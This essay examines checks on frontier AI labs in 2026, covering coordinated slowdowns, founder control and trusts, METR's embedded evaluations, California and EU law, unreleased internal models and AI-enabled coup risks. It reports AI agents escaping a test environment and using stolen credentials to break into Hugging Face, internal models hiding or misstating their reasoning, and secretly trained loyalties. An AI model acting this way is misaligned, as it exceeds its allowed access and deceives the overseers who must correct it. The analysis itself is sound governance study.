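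On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for labs to slow down, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already had powerful commercial and legal incentives to make AI safe. A month later Meta's models had reached the frontier, and Forlini (2026) writes in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown.

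If Zuckerberg sincerely believes that a slowdown would do no good, the principle applies to him. The heads of four rival labs disagree, and he should give that weight, but less than he would give four independent opinions, because three of those leaders were responding to the same essay on the same day.

If he is protecting Meta's profits, the problem is different. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how all the labs might be safer if they slowed down together, but any lab that slows alone risks losing. Humility does not solve that problem, because nobody has misjudged anything. The labs need a way to check on each other. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that the incentive to cheat is enormous, since whoever secretly continues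 could take the lead.

A pause can sometimes work even if one lab refuses to join. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. By that reasoning, if the labs that agree to pause are six months ahead of one that refuses, they can stop for three months without being overtaken.

A lab that pauses alone leaves the others free to carry on. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argued that Anthropic should pause for three months and let outsiders verify it, and that this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. A critic replied that Anthropic could try this only once and that other labs probably wouldn't follow. Anthropic thought a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab was ahead.

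Labs could also agree on a test before anyone knows whose model will fail it. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model shows dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. The labs would still have to agree on the test, but a single optimist or pessimist would have less influence over each decision.

### Who gets a say in founding a lab

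A few people can each found an AGI lab even if everyone else objects, so the principle should apply to them. Suppose a founder estimates that a new lab is worth +0.8 to the world, on the scale Bostrom and colleagues use. If only one other person could start such a lab, the threshold for acting is 0.54 and the founder should go ahead. If there are four potential founders in all, the threshold is 1 and the founder should hold back, although the estimate and the evidence are the same.

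The result of a vote depends on who is counted. Suppose twenty people could start a lab, and five of them want to start one together while the other fifteen are opposed. The vote is 5–0 in favour if only the five are counted, and 15–5 against if all twenty are. It becomes 45–5 against if the count also includes thirty people who could have acquired the means to start a lab but didn't because they thought it a bad idea.

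The founders of a new lab know their plan best, but they chose each other partly because they agreed, and people who leave the same lab together have usually heard the same arguments. A wider vote, among everyone able to start a lab, would include rivals with a commercial reason to keep a newcomer out. Google, for example, had little reason to welcome OpenAI in 2015.

The moral case for counting everyone affected is strong, because an AGI disaster would harm people who never had a say. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could take a step, two of whom favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect are opposed. They think it might be morally better to count the views of the millions. Outsiders know less about AI, but founders can explain a planned lab to them before building it, whereas Ellsberg could not have explained his documents to the public without revealing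 them. Since nobody can hold a worldwide vote, a founder has to imagine the result, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

Founders could instead defer to the law, which allowed the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to start their labs. But Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to laws only where doing so would lift the unilateralist's curse, and a law that lets anyone start a lab doesn't lift it, because the decision still rests with the most optimistic person.

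The group should include everyone who could start an AGI lab in the belief that it would be the careful one. "Better me than them" makes the group smaller still, because a founder can define the step as starting a careful lab run by this particular team. Nobody else can take that step, so the curse seems to disappear, but every other founder can describe their own lab the same way.

A person who wants the decisive role has a reason to keep the group small, and can find a respectable excuse for excluding almost anyone. They can say that the public doesn't understand AI, rivals are biased, governments are slow, and critics have never built anything. Each excuse may be partly true, but if all these people are excluded, those who remain are mostly people who would approve. A larger group might also approve the lab but want someone else to run it. In 2015 Altman put himself on the five-member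 board he proposed for OpenAI.

Founders can guard against this by deciding whom to ask before they know the answers, and by including people who could have started a lab and chose not to. They also have to be willing to drop the plan if the others oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if a country wants to vote on a shared decision but will go ahead whatever the result, the others might fairly exclude it from the vote. A founder who asks for advice after deciding to go ahead is in much the same position.

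## Boards, outside evaluators, law and rules for the models themselves

A founder who wants the decisive role can ask for advice and ignore it. Other people can restrain such a founder only if they have some power of their own, and a legal right may not be enough. OpenAI's directors used their right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and he was back within five days. How well a check on a lab's leaders works depends on who holds it, what they can see, what they can stop, and whether the leaders can remove them. The table shows this for the main checks in late 2026.

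| Check | Who holds it | What they can see | What they can stop | Can the people checked remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Mostly what the company tells them | Nothing directly, but they elect most of the board | Not the founders alone, but founders and employees together can overrule them |
| Staff | A lab's employees | A lot about their own work | Little, unless most of them threaten to leave | Yes, one at a time |
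| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit | Internal data and interviews | Nothing | Anthropic can end their access |
| Californian and EU law | Public officials | What companies and whistleblowers report | Officials can impose fines, and the EU can also take a model off the market | No, but companies can lobby to change the law |
| Rules for models | The model, following rules its maker wrote | Whatever is in front of the model | A task, if the model refuses it | Yes, by retraining the model |

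### Trustees and founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people outside the company a say in who runs it. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and none has a financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can also remove directors.

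When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders, was to hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders agree, nobody can outvote them on ordinary shareholder matters. The trustees still elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To remove Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, the trustees would need directors willing to dismiss him, and might have to replace some current directors first.

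Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. This is a serious weakness, because a chief executive with staff support defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's could also use their votes.

It makes sense to have some way to overrule the trustees, because they are a handful of unelected people who choose their own successors, and they could make serious mistakes too. But Anthropic has given much of that power to the people the trustees are supposed to supervise. The founders also left OpenAI together, and two of them are brother and sister, so their seven opinions are probably far from independent.

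Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. As far as outsiders know, the trustees have never tried to remove a chief executive.

Founders elsewhere face even less supervision. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with theirs. At Meta, Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, so he can outvote everyone else and choose the directors meant to oversee him. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, so they could have given DeepMind its board if they had cared enough. OpenAI is the exception, since its Foundation appoints the directors and no founder has a majority.

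Defenders of founder control say it protects a lab from investors who want faster returns. This helps if the founders are more careful than the investors, but it leaves outsiders relying on the founders' judgment. Brockman and Sutskever refused to rely on Musk's judgment in this way in 2017.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees see much more than trustees do, but a small group of employees can stop very little. The DeepMind staff who objected to the Pentagon agreement did not prevent it. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI worked because nearly all the staff joined, and their aim was to bring back the chief executive.

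In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR to investigate. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

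On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared.

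The researchers gave a different account in an open letter. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

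Both sides agree that the dispute was about information, and at least in Korbak's case it involved an outside evaluator. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for firing them. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A lab does need to keep some secrets, because thieves or careless rivals could use details of how it trains or protects its models. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty, while METR, the organisation Korbak had been talking to, was examining OpenAI's failure. An independent investigator could have reviewed the material without publishing it.

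The three sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will tend to tell evaluators less.

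### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators need what these employees know, and Anthropic has given them unusually good access to it. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When models help build their successors faster, anyone checking a lab's decisions has less time to do it.

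The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, data on staffing and computing power, and employee surveys. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

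Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

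Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good one, because a description of how to accelerate AI research might well make the race worse. But the description would also be commercially valuable, so the company would want to hide it even if it were harmless. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

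Brinsa also describes a case where access let METR correct the public account. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of that time posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, though Anthropic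 might have been about to say so anyway.

METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. The terms of that access have also improved. Anthropic had the right to veto a review published in October, but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish the team's findings. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

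All this depends on Anthropic's consent. The company could decline individual requests for information, and METR has no power to delay a training run. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass the company, but METR's evaluators would lose their inside access. An evaluator that depends on a company's consent also has a reason to be tactful.

### What the law can reach

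A law can bind developers without their consent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that can raise $81.3 billion in one share offering.

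The Californian law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's three researchers were reporting such a danger, but this gap matters for anyone in a similar position.

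The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are strongest over companies that want to sell in Europe. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

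Anthropic tried to help write the US federal law that would bind it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

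There is good reason to set a high bar for blocking models, since officials can misuse that power or side with a favoured company. But officials would have to prove the danger before it was obvious, mostly with evidence held by the lab. Given how much even METR could not publish, the government would need its own right to inspect the lab well before going to court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see information that the public cannot.

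Labs have little chance of binding each other instead. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

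The subscribers may well lose, because saying similar things in public does not prove an agreement. But the suit shows why it is hard for the labs to slow down together, since they have no reason to rely on each other's mere statements that they would like to, and a contract with dates and penalties would give plaintiffs the evidence they now lack. American companies can usually lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, so leaders who sincerely want everyone to slow down have a safer route than a private pact, though Congress may take longer than they think they have.

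### Models that never leave the building

Many of these checks assume that a lab will eventually release its models, which may not happen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

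Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals is sensible, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a lab never releases a model, customers and independent researchers can't examine it, and tests before release, such as those Hassabis proposed for his Standards Body, never take place. The European Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the market, and the AI Act may not apply to one that a company uses only internally. The lab can still use the model for research, including research on the next model.

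Trustees, staff and embedded evaluators can still observe an unreleased model, and California can to some extent, through the reports on internal use. As an example of what evaluators can do, METR's assessment used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so its measurements included models the public never got. But METR had not asked for access to those models, which it would need to test how they behaved.

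When a lab keeps its best model for internal use instead of selling it, rivals and critics can't use it, and a few executives may have research, cyber or planning abilities that nobody else can match. A company could do this for safety reasons and end up with the kind of advantage that OpenAI's founders had feared DeepMind would gain.

### Why a workforce of AIs removes an old check

Anyone who wanted to misuse that advantage would once have needed many people's help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need has long protected societies. Someone seizing a country needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work could let a small group seize power without them.

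The report describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally for its users while serving that person's interests. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup, such as designing weapons or planning strategy. The head of an AI project might be able to do all three, whereas a general or a president would probably need that person's help.

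Ball (2026) makes a similar argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, on a blog hosted by OpenAI, where he works. He points out that states have also needed people to be willing to pay taxes, and that revenue from data centres could replace much of what they pay. People might then keep voting but have little bargaining power.

The same reasoning applies to a lab's own staff. OpenAI's employees could force the board to give in in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI did most of the research, threatening to resign would give staff little leverage. That could help a board as well as a chief executive, because directors who dismissed a dishonest leader would no longer have to fear losing the research to that leader's next company. Either way, power would shift to whoever controlled the AI workforce. Labs have not reached that point, although Brinsa reports that Anthropic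 staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

### Rules that tell a model to refuse

If AI replaces the people who might have refused, developers can try to make the AI refuse too. Anthropic attempts this with the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic".

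The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Less extreme cases call for judgment. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These tests are sensible, but a clever insider could divide a plan into small tasks that each look harmless. Unlike a soldier ordered to fire on protesters, Claude might then not see the harm it was helping to cause.

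OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. The December 2025 version says that humanity should control how AI is used and shaped, and rules out using the models for mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life. The document's most basic rules take priority over instructions from developers and users. These principles would forbid much of what a coup requires, but OpenAI does not name itself as a possible usurper as plainly as Anthropic does.

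In both cases, the company that the model might have to refuse can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised ones do not fully fit it. A leader planning to seize power would probably not use a model trained to object. Under the constitution, Claude should also not resist retraining, even if it believes the company is behaving very badly. It may stop helping, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people in charge.

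Anthropic has a strong reason for this limit. Nobody can yet be sure that a model's values are good, and a model that fights its makers whenever it disapproves of them is among the things safety researchers fear most. But the limit also means that a model's refusal only delays a determined company until it trains a replacement.

The rules would be more useful if a leader could not change them alone. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that labs publish such rules, have outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and prevent any small group from getting powerful models without safeguards. A lab could also require approval from several people, including some outside the company, before anyone trains a model under different rules. Inspectors would need to examine the internal models as well as the public ones. Even then they might miss something because, according to Mills's sources, the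 most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it.

Ball borrows James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" cannot restrain power by themselves. Madison, who helped write the American constitution, proposed giving other people enough power to defend the written limits.

### One project or several

Some people would rather reduce the number of labs than build checks around each one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure laboratory under several governments, with a ban on equally advanced work elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. He thought private startups could not protect it from Chinese spies and should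 not control something so powerful.

One project has an obvious advantage if the danger is that somebody acts alone. Suppose each of *k* labs has an independent chance *u* of taking a disastrous step. Merging them into a project that is no more careful reduces the overall chance from 1 − (1 − *u*)^*k* to *u*. Let *t* be the extra chance that somebody uses the single project to seize power, and treat that as equally bad. Ignoring the small chance of both disasters, merging is worthwhile if

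*t* < 1 − (1 − *u*)^*k* − *u*

If four labs each carry a 16% risk of an accident, merging them lowers the overall risk by about 34 percentage points, so it would be worth accepting a substantial danger of tyranny. If each carries a 2% risk, merging lowers it by only about 6 points. If all four labs would make the same mistake, merging doesn't lower it at all. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who is very worried about accidents may favour a merger that someone more worried about tyrants would reject.

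In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed centralising Western AGI development, mainly because it would concentrate power. They accepted that centralising would reduce racing among Western companies, but thought it might provoke a more intense race with China. They were also unsure that it would improve security, because a single project would have more resources for defence but would attract more determined spies. When there are several labs, they can at least compare their work, and employees who distrust one can move to another.

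A state-run project would have some checks that companies lack. Legislators could cut its budget, courts could review its actions and voters could replace the head of government. But secrecy would weaken all of these checks. It could also keep an objector from warning colleagues, as it did with Rotblat at Los Alamos, and a project that used AI for most of the work might have few colleagues to warn.

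An international project would spread control among governments. If each had a veto, no single leader could misuse the AI, but the most pessimistic or self-interested government could block a good use. If a majority could decide, countries in the minority might fear the project as much as they now fear a foreign company. Either way, the project's director would have a more decisive role than the head of any lab today, and people who want such a role would have more reason to compete for the post.

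Ball favours a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. Governments might get closer to that by leaving several labs in place and giving one public body the power to halt them all. A body that can halt AI but not build it has less to gain from abusing its position, and its honest mistakes would mostly delay useful work. It would still need oversight, because its officials could stop every lab except one and so create a single project that nobody had agreed to.
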